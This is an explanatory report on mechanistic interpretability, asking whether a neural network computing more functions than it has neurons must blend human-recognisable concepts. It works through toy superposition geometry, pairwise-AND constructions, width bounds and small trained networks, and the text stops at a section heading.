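# Whether computation in superposition requires mixing together natural, human-recognisable concepts

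## The question and the terms it uses

In computation in superposition, a layer of a neural network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons by having many functions share the same neurons. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies trained networks by trying to break them into parts small enough to explain. Sharing makes single neurons hard to explain, because each one helps compute many functions. It is less clear whether the quantities the network works with are also mixed. They may be quantities that people would recognise, spread over shared neurons, or they may be blends of things that people name separately.

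*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a blog post by Lawrence Chan (April 2024), gives several reasons why a neuron might respond to things that seem unrelated. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, added another in a comment. A model might use a limited number of concepts, each with its own direction in the network's internal space, and people might not have those concepts. Bushnaq imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and examines a direction that tracks the estimated entropy of a physical system (roughly, how many microscopic arrangements fit what one can measure from outside). The reading goes up when the system gets warmer and when two separate pockets of different gases mix. The researcher sees two triggers that seem unrelated and concludes that the direction is a meaningless mixture.

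Chan replied that the post already covered this under the possibility that a computation needs to mix "natural" concepts, because people don't observe entropy directly but derive it to model the environment better. Chan then conceded that unfamiliarity seemed the more central point.

Entropy is probably a natural concept, meaning that it corresponds to a real regularity whether or not anyone has noticed it. It is a combined variable, because its value depends on several separately named quantities, such as temperature, volume and composition. It is also a derived quantity, which an observer works out from measurements because it helps prediction. Yet a physicist would not call it a mixture of concepts. Entropy is human-recognisable to the physicist but not to the researcher in Bushnaq's example. That example also involves no superposition, since the imagined model has few concepts and plenty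 of room for them.

### Neurons, directions and overlap

A neuron is one unit of a layer. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers its neurons produce for one input, so a layer of a thousand neurons gives a point in a thousand-dimensional space.

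A feature is a property or quantity that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation vector as the sum of each active feature's direction multiplied by its value. To recover one feature, a later part of the network (or a researcher) takes a weighted sum of the activations, called a read-off, with weights that match the feature's direction. Read-offs are exact when all the directions are perpendicular, but a space has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions.

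Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. For example, three features can share two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues report that if the three are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Suppose feature A points along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). If only A is active, with value 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). Taking its dot product with each feature's direction gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The two negative numbers are interference, the error that one feature causes in the reading of another. A ReLU sets them to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0, so in this case all three features are recovered exactly from two numbers.

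If A and B both have value 1, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the read-offs after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each active feature is read at half its true value. If all three features are active, their directions cancel, the vector is (0, 0), and all three read-offs are 0. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input. If each feature is independently active on one input in a hundred, only about one in a hundred of the inputs with any active feature has more than one, but that share rises to more than half if each feature is active half the time.

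Chan notes that the number of nearly perpendicular directions, up to some fixed small overlap, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A wide layer can therefore hold a great many features with far less overlap than the triangle has.

Someone who has only the activation vectors does not know which directions matter. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, traces the search for methods of finding them to *Toy Models of Superposition* and to frustration over unreadable neurons. The best-known method is the sparse autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how its encoder turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by those numbers. Training penalises both the rebuilding error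 and the total size of the numbers, which favours explanations with few active directions. Run on data from the triangle, a successful sparse autoencoder would return A, B and C but not their meanings, which a person or another model supplies afterwards by looking at the inputs on which each direction is strongly active.

### An observation and the explanations for it

A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer. Such neurons are everywhere. Chan mentions vision neurons that fire on poetry and on dice, and recalls an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, under 2 percent. (Some of the failures may be neurons with no readable pattern of any sort, which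 is a different trouble.)

Chan's main point is that polysemanticity is something researchers observe, while superposition is one hypothesis about why they observe it. Superposition implies polysemanticity, because if a layer linearly represents more features than it has neurons, some neuron must respond to more than one feature. But polysemanticity doesn't imply superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. In superposition no such rotation exists, because there are more features than axes.

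Some published work still conflates superposition with polysemanticity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the polysemantic state of most neurons as "a direct consequence of superposition". The confusion may come partly from the term "superposition", which is borrowed from quantum mechanics. Chan reports Jason Gross's remark that a superposed state in quantum mechanics is simply one that does not line up with what an observer can measure, and does not require an excess of anything. Barez and colleagues more carefully treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They warn that neither polysemantic neurons nor the success of sparse autoencoders establishes it, since sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

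Chan lists three other explanations. The first is that the features are perpendicular but do not line up with neurons, as in the two-neuron case above. This might happen because training reached a workable but untidy solution, because two features occur together so often that one neuron represents a weighted blend of them, or because the computation works best when each neuron mixes its inputs, as in the usual way for a ReLU layer to approximate the product of two numbers. The second is nonlinear representation, in which a direction alone does not determine the meaning. Researchers at the company Conjecture found that scaling up the activations in one layer of an image classifier could change its output from "cougar" to "fire screen", which is hard to reconcile with the view that length encodes only strength. The third is that the network has no features in any useful sense. It could in principle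 memorise its data in something like a lookup table, with the answers stored in the binary digits of its weights. Chan doubts that training would ever produce the known constructions of this kind, because they need such extreme weights.

Chan had no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and thought that superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity people observe. More recently, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) argues that some of the apparent mixing of concepts comes from neurons that respond to a shared word form. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "bank" will fire for both the lender and the riverside.

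### Mixed neurons or mixed variables

The entropy case was supposed to belong under a heading in Chan's post about mixing natural features "in each neuron". Bushnaq's comment was about a direction and what it tracks. The reply conflated neurons with directions, which is easy to do and causes much of the confusion over the question.

In this report, a neuron is shared if it contributes to computing several distinct variables. A variable is any quantity that the network's own computation depends on, however it is stored. A variable is combined if it is a single quantity whose value depends on several things that people name separately. In the triangle, the first of the two numbers changes with A, B and C, but the network still has three separate variables. A neuron used only for entropy would be the opposite case, with one combined variable and no sharing. A large network could easily have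 both, with an entropy direction that overlaps thousands of others.

The triangle's variables are not entirely clean either, since the read-off for A drops to 0.5 when B is also active. But this dependence on B is an error. It does little harm only because such collisions are rare, and the network would do better without it. Entropy, by contrast, is useful because it depends on both temperature and composition, and a network that lost either part would predict worse. So when a reading responds to several things, one has to know whether the response to each of them helps.

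Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition noisily simulates a much larger and sparser network in which every feature has its own neuron. On this view, the variables are the clean ones of the larger network, and they share neurons because the smaller network compresses the larger one. It doesn't follow that people would recognise these variables, since the larger network might well have a neuron for entropy.

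The definition of "feature" can settle this question by accident. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and say explicitly that it need not have a natural human description. A page later, they use "feature" for any model representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. Read strictly, the second usage makes every feature human-recognisable by definition, and Bushnaq's entropy direction would not count as a feature for the researcher who examined it. The question is substantive only if "feature" can also refer to things nobody has named yet.

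### What "requires" can mean

To say that computation in superposition *requires* mixing might mean that no setting of the weights could do the job without it. The counting argument proves this for shared neurons and plain storage. For combined variables, the triangle is a counterexample, because it works while keeping the variables separate. But the triangle only covers storage, which is easier than computation. A layer that computes has to pass overlapping signals through its nonlinear functions before anything separates them, and the triangle does not show that the variables can still be kept separate in that case.

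A weaker claim is that mixing is more efficient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats polysemantic neurons as a possibly efficient code when dimensions are scarce, features are sparse and the task can tolerate some interference. The triangle's designer could have kept A and B perpendicular and dropped C. Whether that is worse depends on how rare the features are and how much C matters, so any claim about efficiency is conditional. The claim can hold for variables as well as neurons. When two features tend to occur together and there is room for only one, the small networks of Elhage and colleagues keep something close to their sum.

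The weakest claim is that training tends to produce mixing. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, cites work by Lecomte and colleagues on "incidental polysemanticity", in which a network overlaps distinct features even though it has enough neurons for all of them. Chan found much the same in small networks trained to compute absolute values or the logical AND of pairs of inputs. The best solution aligned features with neurons, but training often missed it, and even networks wide enough to reach zero error every time were still polysemantic. Since mixing arose in those networks when it was neither forced nor needed for a better score, a mixed neuron in a trained model is poor evidence that the task called for mixing.

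### Why the answer matters for labels

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a large model, and the inputs that activate it most seem unrelated. If neurons mix concepts but the model's variables do not, this suggests that the direction is wrong, and a better dictionary should split it into parts that each have an ordinary name. If the variable itself combines concepts, splitting it is a mistake. A finer dictionary might divide entropy into features with readable labels, "warm gas" and "gases mixing", and lose the single quantity that the model uses.

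The standard check for an overlooked common theme is to see whether the neuron also responds to other things that share it. An explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what are polysemantic neurons*, gives the example of a vision neuron that fires on cats and cars. If it were tracking sleekness, it should also fire on snakes and ferrets. Researchers generated many images that strongly activated such a neuron and got only cats and cars, so sleekness did not explain its activity. This is a good test, but it works because the person running it already has the concept of sleekness and knows what else is sleek. Bushnaq's researcher has no such candidate to try. A LessWrong post, *polysemanticity is a misnomer*, makes a related point with tarouf, an Iranian concept that English speakers need several words to describe. The post raises the question of whether a Persian speaker would then have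 to count those English words as polysemantic.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) take the strongest position in *Position: We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that humans and machines have differing concepts, and conclude that people will need to coin new words for some of what models represent. How often that assumption holds in real models is an empirical question, but the entropy case shows the risk of ignoring such differences. A researcher who labels the direction "temperature" will be right on nearly every example in which something heats up, but a monitoring tool based on that label will misreport the model's state when two cold gases mix.

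## How a layer computes more functions than it has neurons

It is easiest to see whether variables can stay separate while a layer computes with them in a small, well-defined task. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study one of the simplest in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. There are m features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and the layer must compute the logical AND of every pair. The AND of features 1 and 2 is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. With a thousand features, the layer must compute 499,500 ANDs, one for each pair.

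### One neuron per pair, or shared neurons

The straightforward solution uses one neuron for each pair of features. For features 1 and 2, the neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The value inside the ReLU is 1 if both features are present, 0 if only one is, and −1 if neither is, which the ReLU turns into 0. This is exact and each neuron computes only one function, but a thousand features need 499,500 neurons.

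The shared solution connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each, and gives it a bias of −1. The neuron outputs 0 if at most one feature in its subset is present, 1 if two are, 2 if three are, and so on. A single neuron's output does not show which two features are present. But one can find "1 AND 2" by averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both features.

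Suppose there are three such neurons, connected to the feature subsets {1, 2, 7}, {1, 2, 9} and {1, 2, 5}.

| Features present | Neuron {1, 2, 7} | Neuron {1, 2, 9} | Neuron {1, 2, 5} | Read-off of "1 AND 2" | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4/3 | 1 |

The 1/3 is interference from the last neuron, which fires for 1 and 5 exactly as it would for 1 and 2. Only the zeros from the other two neurons lower the average.

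Computing an AND to within 1/3 isn't worth much, because a weighted sum with no nonlinear step can do better. The formula (x1 + x2)/2 − 1/4 gives −1/4, 1/4 or 3/4 when neither, one or both features are present, so it is never off by more than 1/4. But such estimates are useless for further computation. If one adds the estimates for "1 AND 2" and "3 AND 4", the total depends only on how many of the four features are present, so it is the same when 1 and 2 are present as when 1 and 3 are. A layer usefully computes the ANDs only if its error is well below 1/4.

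More neurons make this possible. In a layer of 10,000 neurons where each feature has a 5 percent chance of connecting to any given neuron, two features such as 1 and 2 share about 25 neurons (0.05 × 0.05 × 10,000). On average, 5 percent of those also connect to feature 5, so when features 1 and 5 are present, the read-off of "1 AND 2" averages around 0.05 instead of 1/3. With a thousand features, the layer provides read-offs for all 499,500 ANDs, about 50 times as many as it has neurons. Each neuron connects to about 50 features and contributes to roughly 1,250 different ANDs.

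A wider layer can lower the average error because it allows sparser wiring. With 40,000 neurons and a 2.5 percent chance of connection, two features still share 25 neurons, and the average error halves. Adding neurons while keeping the chance of connection at 5 percent would make the errors more even but would not change their average. Hänni and colleagues let the chance of connection fall as one over the square root of the number of neurons, apart from logarithmic factors, and the error falls at the same rate.

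The scheme also needs sparsity. If a hundred of the thousand features were present at once, the typical neuron in the 10,000-neuron layer would have five present features in its subset and would output 4. The read-off of a pair would then be about 4 if neither feature were present, 5 if one were, and 6 if both were. It would only count how many of the two were present, which a weighted sum can do without a nonlinear step.

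### How wide the layer has to be

Hänni and colleagues prove that when each of m features arrives as a separate number, a single layer can make the AND of every pair readable to within any chosen error ε, as long as no more than a fixed number of features are present at once. The number of neurons needed grows roughly as (log m)⁸/ε², compared with m² for the plain solution.

The theorem describes what happens as m grows without limit, and it is a poor guide to the size of real layers. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that for a million features the eighth power of the logarithm (to base 2) is about 25 billion. If the permitted error is 0.1, dividing by ε² raises this to 2.5 trillion, which is five times what the plain solution needs. Much of that requirement comes from guaranteeing that no combination of features has a large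 error. In the layer of 10,000 neurons the average error is small, but there are hundreds of millions of ways to choose a pair and a third feature, and a few of them will have far larger errors.

In a real network the inputs would usually be in superposition already, so the layer has to read the features off before it can combine them. One set of weights can do both, but each neuron then picks up a small stray reading even from the absent features in its subset. With n neurons and n input dimensions, each neuron connects to about m/√n features, and each stray reading is about 1/√n in size and as likely to be negative as positive. Because random signs partly cancel, the total grows only with the square root of the number of readings. The total is therefore about √m/n^(3/4), which stays below 1 as long as n is larger than m^(2/3).

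The paper is not consistent about this exponent. The abstract and the opening diagram give m^(2/3), the formal theorem for a single layer gives √m, and a corollary allows m to be any fixed power of n, so the required width could be an arbitrarily small power of m. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because all of them are upper limits on the width needed and a smaller limit implies the larger ones. The corollary also concerns dense random weights instead of sparse wiring. But the proofs in the main text are sketches and parts of the appendix are still in note form, so the safest figure to quote is m^(2/3), which the rough count also gives. For a million features, that is 10,000 neurons before logarithmic factors, compared with half a trillion for the plain solution.

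### Many layers

Each layer's errors become part of the next layer's input, so Hänni and colleagues require read-offs to be accurate to within ε on every input. A more common and weaker standard requires only a threshold that separates inputs with the feature from those without it. They show that features meeting only the weaker standard can be useless for further computation. If some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the threshold, there may be no layer that makes the AND of two such features separable.

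They add an error-correcting layer after each layer of ANDs. This layer reads every feature and writes each one that is present to its own small random set of neurons, as +1 or −1. It then rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number with a staircase-shaped function built from ReLUs, so that a neuron at 1.2 returns to 1. Rounding works while the errors are below a third. It can fail when three or more present features write to the same neuron, but sparsity makes that rare. ReLU outputs are never negative, so ANDs that share an input tend to overlap in the same direction. Without the random signs, their errors would add up instead of cancelling.

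A network that alternates the two kinds of layer can imitate a logic circuit with m gates in each layer. Its width is about m^(2/3)s², where s is the largest number of features present at once. It needs twice as many layers as the circuit and is right on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. The circuit contains only selected gates. A network could not keep combining every pair of outputs layer after layer, since 499,500 ANDs already form about 125 billion pairs.

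Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights and no bias makes all the ANDs readable. To read off "1 AND 2", one adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights from features 1 and 2 have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. If only feature 1 is present, the weight from feature 2 doesn't affect any output, so the two groups have the same average output and cancel. If both are present, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and produce larger outputs on average, which leaves a positive difference that one can rescale to 1.

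This makes it more plausible that training could find something similar. It also means that an AND can be readable from a layer even if the network doesn't use it, so being able to read it is not enough to show that it is one of the network's variables. *Compressed Computation* (2025) examines small trained networks on the same task.

### How few neurons are too few

Adler and Shavit (2024) also give a lower bound in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They consider a network that must compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs, in the order listed. The architecture is the same for every list, and only the weights change. Different lists therefore need different weights, so the weights must hold enough information to distinguish every possible list.

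For example, choosing one AND out of 499,500 takes about 19 bits, so a list of 10,000 ANDs takes about 190,000 bits. If the network were one square weight matrix with one bit per weight, the layer would need at least about 435 neurons, because 435² is about 190,000. In general, the weights need on the order of m′ log m′ bits to compute m′ such functions. With a fixed number of layers and bits per weight, the width must be at least about √(m′ log m′), so a layer of n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n of them.

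The argument holds for any activation function, and it still holds if the network gets some inputs wrong. Shi and colleagues add that one must measure the error rate on inputs where exactly one listed pair is present, because a network that always answered 0 could be right on most of the inputs with two present features.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches the limit. It uses about √m′ · log m′ neurons, and its answers are exact after a final threshold at 1/2. For features that appear in only a few ANDs, the network assigns each output its own random set of neurons and routes both of that output's inputs to them. For features that appear in many ANDs, it gives each input a reusable set of neurons, as in the construction of Hänni and colleagues. The basic version allows only two features to be present at a time, and allowing each additional feature more than doubles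 the width.

A layer can store exponentially more features than it can compute. If the number of features present at once is fixed, m′ features fit into on the order of log m′ dimensions. The number of dimensions needed also rises with the number of features present at once, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that it rises nearly as the square of that number if plain weighted sums have to recover the features' values.

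Hänni and colleagues compute the ANDs of all pairs of m features, about m²/2 of them, with m^(2/3) neurons or fewer. Adler and Shavit's limit would seem to require at least about 0.7m. Shi and colleagues explain the difference by what the network has to be able to do. The limit applies to a design that must be able to compute any list of pairs it is given. Computing every pair is one fixed task, so the weights need no information about which pairs to compute. We can therefore infer little from the limit about how small a network for one particular, convenient task could be.

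Results of this kind also differ in whether they count stored dimensions or computing units. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, ask how many dimensions a stored vector needs if threshold units are to read every pairwise AND from it. With k of m features present, and k growing more slowly than any power of m, the number is between 2k log m and 16k log m. The lowest figure applies when all outputs must be right with high probability and the threshold is tuned. The highest applies when the expected number of errors must approach zero and the threshold is halfway between the values for true and false. The two error criteria are not equivalent because the gates share features, so one unlucky draw produces many errors at once. Each AND still has its own readout unit in this model, so the stored vector is smaller but the number of computing units is not.

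### From logic gates to whole networks

The same trick works for small neural networks as well as logic gates. In 2024 Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel described a way to pack many small networks, which they call circuits, into one large network whose neurons the circuits share. Their arithmetic for more than one layer was wrong, because errors grew too quickly from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, published in June 2025, corrects it.

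In the repaired version, each neuron of a small network has several copies spread over the large one, and no two small networks share more than one of these neurons at any point. Averaging the copies recovers the original value, as it does for an AND. Suppose the large network has n neurons per layer, each small network has w, and at most z small networks are active on any input. The large network can then hold about n²/(z²w²) small networks, ignoring logarithmic factors. With n = 10,000, w = 10 and z = 5, that is 40,000 small networks, compared with 1,000 if each had its own neurons.

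Most of the error comes from circuits that should be idle. Signals from the active circuits leak into them and return as noise in the next layer, so the problem does not appear until the second layer. The construction therefore assumes that small disturbances have no effect on an idle circuit. Otherwise, it puts almost no restrictions on what the circuits compute. One could compute the entropy of a gas from its temperature and composition, and another could detect French.

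### The argument from scarcity

It may not follow from this that a network with too few neurons has to mix concepts, although the argument is tempting. Its steps are as follows.

1. The network needs more functions than the layer has neurons.
2. The functions are really different, in that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.
3. Each function must be readable with a small error.
4. Therefore the functions cannot each have a neuron of their own, and some neurons must contribute to several functions.
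5. Therefore the network's variables are mixtures of natural concepts.

Steps 1 to 3 all matter. Whether a network needs so many functions depends on its task and on what training rewards. The requirement that functions be different excludes those that need no extra neurons. For instance, the exclusive OR of two features (one or the other but not both) equals x1 + x2 − 2(x1 AND x2), so a layer that provides the inputs and their AND needs no more neurons for it. If errors of a quarter were acceptable, a layer would need no neurons to compute ANDs.

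Those three premises imply by simple counting that neurons must be shared, but they don't imply that variables must be mixed, as the two solutions to the pairwise task show. With a thousand features, the plain network and the shared network produce the same 499,500 variables. A variable such as "1 AND 2" is combined in the thin sense that it depends on two things people name separately. The task requires that combination, so it is also present in the plain network, where each neuron computes only one variable. Replacing half a million dedicated neurons with 10,000 shared ones changes what each neuron responds to, but each read-off still targets the same named function.

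Shared neurons imply mixed variables only if the neurons' outputs are themselves the variables. There is some support for this assumption. Each neuron in the 10,000-neuron layer computes a definite quantity, which is how far the number of present features in its subset of fifty exceeds one. Describing the layer by its neurons is also shorter, because listing the features in every neuron's subset takes about 500,000 entries, while listing the neurons that serve every pair takes about 12.5 million. Someone looking for the most compact description might well prefer this one, and its quantities are blends that nobody would recognise.

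The choice between the two descriptions depends on how later layers use the outputs. If the fifty features were signs of an illness, and a later layer used "at least two signs" as a diagnosis, the neuron's output would be a sensible variable in its own right. In the construction, however, the subsets are random. One could redraw them all and adjust the read-offs to match. Every neuron would then compute something different, but later layers would receive the same ANDs, apart from small errors. Because the ANDs stay fixed through this change, they are better candidates than the neurons' outputs for the variables the network works with.

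So computation in superposition does not strictly require combined variables, because several working examples do not use them.

### The trace that interference leaves

Someone who thinks that variables are mixed might reply that the read-offs are inexact. In the three-neuron case, the read-off of "1 AND 2" was 1/3 rather than 0 when features 1 and 5 were present. What the later layers receive therefore depends on feature 5, so perhaps the variable is a blend, with a large share of one function and small shares of many others.

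No choice of weights can remove all contamination. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives the standard lower limit. If F features share n dimensions and each read-off is scaled to give 1 for its own feature, the average squared reading from another feature is at least (F − n)/(n(F − 1)). For three features in two dimensions this is 1/4, so the typical (root-mean-square) stray reading is at least 1/2, which the triangle of directions achieves. For 499,500 ANDs in 10,000 neurons, the typical stray reading is at least about 0.01.

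But the limit applies to weighted sums, and a network also has nonlinear functions. Borobia and colleagues distinguish between recovering the sizes of features and recovering which features are present. A weighted sum can never recover the sizes exactly when features outnumber dimensions, but a threshold can recover exactly which features are present. A read-off of 0.05 falls below a threshold of 1/2 and becomes 0, so feature 5 no longer affects the result. The final threshold in Adler and Shavit's construction and the rounding layers of Hänni and colleagues both rely on this. The objection therefore fails for yes/no features wherever the network removes interference by thresholding or rounding.

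It is stronger for quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature. A threshold cannot restore a reading of 20.3 to 20, because 20.3 might be correct. The trace may then stay in the variable permanently, but it is still an error, unlike the useful dependence of entropy on temperature.

That defence assumes that interference is just noise, which is true in the constructions because they use random directions and subsets. Interference in real models seems to be less random. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published dictionaries of feature directions and found average squared cross-talk between 0.6 and 20 percent above the lower limit, whereas random directions came within 0.05 percent of it. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model also came close to the limit, so the excess reflects something the models learned. In their analysis, the excess measures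 how unevenly the features share the available space.

This makes it risky to treat all overlap as noise, though it doesn't show that the extra overlap is useful to the models. If feature 5 often occurs with features 1 and 2, a small positive trace of 5 is weak evidence for "1 AND 2", so training might do little to remove it.

### The clean features are an assumption

A more serious objection is that these models assume what is in dispute. The proofs begin with m separate yes/no features, only a few of which are present on any input, and then show that a network can preserve and combine them. The variables come out clean because the proofs define them that way at the start.

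The objection is right that the constructions show only that variables can share neurons and still be kept separate. They give no evidence that the variables of a trained language model are separate, or that it has a definite set of them. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that many real features may be continuous, that it is open whether a significant fraction of features are sparse in practice, and that their whole view of network computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused". Adler and Shavit likewise note that structured yes/no functions do not fully capture the continuous nature of modern models.

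Even with this objection, the argument from scarcity fails. It is that a shortage of neurons *forces* variables to mix, but a network that starts with clean features can keep them clean despite the shortage. If real networks do have mixed variables, the cause must be something other than the shortage, such as the data, the task or the course of training.

The assumption may be testable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from one fixed dictionary, and examines what would distinguish that dictionary from others. Put informally in terms of words, its main result is that if a vocabulary describes every situation briefly, any vocabulary with one fewer word that still describes everything perfectly must use twice as many words for some situation. Under the paper's conditions, shrinking the dictionary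 therefore makes some descriptions much longer, which is a reason to prefer the original directions that does not depend on anyone's opinion of them.

The theorem does not imply that a real model has such a dictionary, or that people would recognise the entries. An atomic feature needs no name, just as the features in the pairwise-AND proofs are only numbered from 1 to m. A model that often had to describe gases might well have an entry for entropy if leaving it out made the descriptions longer.

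## What small trained networks do when neurons are scarce

The constructions show that some settings of the weights let variables share neurons and still stay separate, but training might never reach those settings. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. Several researchers have therefore trained small networks on tasks with more functions than neurons and examined the solutions.

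### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

The test that others have argued over comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025). The network has 50 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs. Each input is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The network must output the ReLU of each input. One neuron can do this perfectly for one input, so a network that doesn't share neurons between inputs can handle only 50 of them and has to ignore the rest.

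If the network ignores an active input, the squared error averages 1/6. This is because the correct output is zero when the input is negative, which is half the time, and x² averages 1/3 when it is positive. If the network ignores half its inputs, the average error is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better than this, which Braun and colleagues took as evidence that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

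Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another reason for the low loss. The original design spread the 100 inputs over 1,000 dimensions along fixed random directions, and a residual connection carried the input around the neurons and added it to the output. The random directions were only nearly perpendicular, although 1,000 dimensions have room for 100 exactly perpendicular ones. As a result, the residual connection added to each output a small amount of every other input, typically about 3 percent of its size (1/√1,000). The target was each input's ReLU plus the exact input, so the neurons also had to correct for these additions. In effect, they had to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a fixed table of small coefficients that mixes every input into every output.

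Bhagat and colleagues then varied M directly. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the 0.083 baseline on sparse inputs. As they increased the typical coefficient from zero, the loss fell until that coefficient reached about 0.03, then rose. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without mixing, its loss went straight back to the baseline. Weights they built by hand from M alone also beat the baseline, though by less than the trained network did. Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single runs without error bars, and nobody has fully worked out how the mixing helps the trained network. But the advantage seems unlikely to come from computing extra ReLUs, since it disappears when the ReLUs are all that is left to compute.

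The target mixed the inputs, so training rewarded the network for mixing them. The network responded to all 100 inputs about equally and spread each one over several neurons. Someone looking only at the weights would have seen shared neurons and might have wrongly concluded that a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing.

### The same task with a different loss

Stefan Heimersheim, an author of both papers, returned to the problem in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, July 2026). The two researchers removed the residual connection, which left the plain ReLUs as the target. Each input was active 2 percent of the time, so about two were active at once. Under the usual squared error, the network learned half of the functions perfectly and did not learn the other half. The researchers then replaced the squared error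 with the fourth power of the error.

This might help because ignoring an active input causes one large error, while sharing neurons causes small errors on many outputs. Suppose the choice is between one error of 1 and ten errors of 0.35. Ignoring the input gives the lower total when the errors are squared (1 against about 1.2), but sharing gives a much lower total when they are raised to the fourth power (about 0.15 against 1).

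The trained networks followed this pattern. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how unevenly the error was spread across the 100 functions by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio is 1 when half the functions have no error and the other half all have the same error, and 0 when every function has the same error. Training on squared error gave a ratio of 0.999. Training on the fourth power of the error gave about 0.03, and every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, gave between 0.028 and 0.046. The results hardly varied over ten random starts.

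They also worked out most of how the network does it. Each input has a strong positive connection (about 0.34) to between five and seven of the 50 neurons, which they call its codeword, and a very weak negative connection (about −0.02) to the others. Each neuron belongs to between 10 and 12 codewords. A positive input switches on its codeword, and the output layer detects the pattern. A negative input pushes the same neurons below zero, so they output nothing, as the ReLU requires. Two codewords share about half a neuron on average, so most pairs of inputs share one neuron or none. The code resembles the random wiring that Hänni and colleagues proposed for logical ANDs, but the network learned it in training.

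To check that the codewords identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity produced by one input onto the codeword of another. For every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, the strongest output was then the one for the second input. They also replaced all the weights with a formula with three adjustable numbers: one strength for connections inside the codeword, another for those outside it, and a scale for the output. With the network's own codewords, the formula gave a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for ignoring half the inputs.

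Replacing the codewords with newly generated ones, arranged to overlap as little as possible, worked just as well under the same formula, with 1.12 times the trained loss. Every neuron then responds to a different set of inputs than before, but the network computes the same hundred functions to nearly the same accuracy. So the particular mix of inputs a neuron responds to matters little here, as in the constructions with random subsets.

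When only one input is active, its output is about 0.81 of what it should be. An active input leaks through shared neurons into the outputs for inactive inputs, and shrinking all the outputs reduces the leak but also makes the active input's output too small. Some details of the weights are also unexplained. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have weaker connections, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation in connection strength. But the strengths vary almost as much in designed codes where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords.

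Borobia and colleagues found that the choice of loss had the same effect in 400 small networks, which covered four widths, two ratios of features to neurons and two levels of sparsity. They measured the least cross-talk that any weighted-sum read-off could achieve for each network's feature directions. It was 1.0002 times the theoretical minimum with the fourth-power loss, but about 19 to 32 times the minimum with squared error. The higher figures are what one would expect if many features had almost no direction of their own.

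But squared error doesn't always prevent sharing. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the storage model of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 independent and equally important features, about 50 of them active at once. Narrow layers stored more features than they had dimensions but left others out, even though all the features were statistically alike. Above a critical width, every feature had a direction. That width grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once. In both experiments, when the features were independent and the network could not handle them all, it dropped some and kept the rest distinct.

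### Other shared codes that training finds

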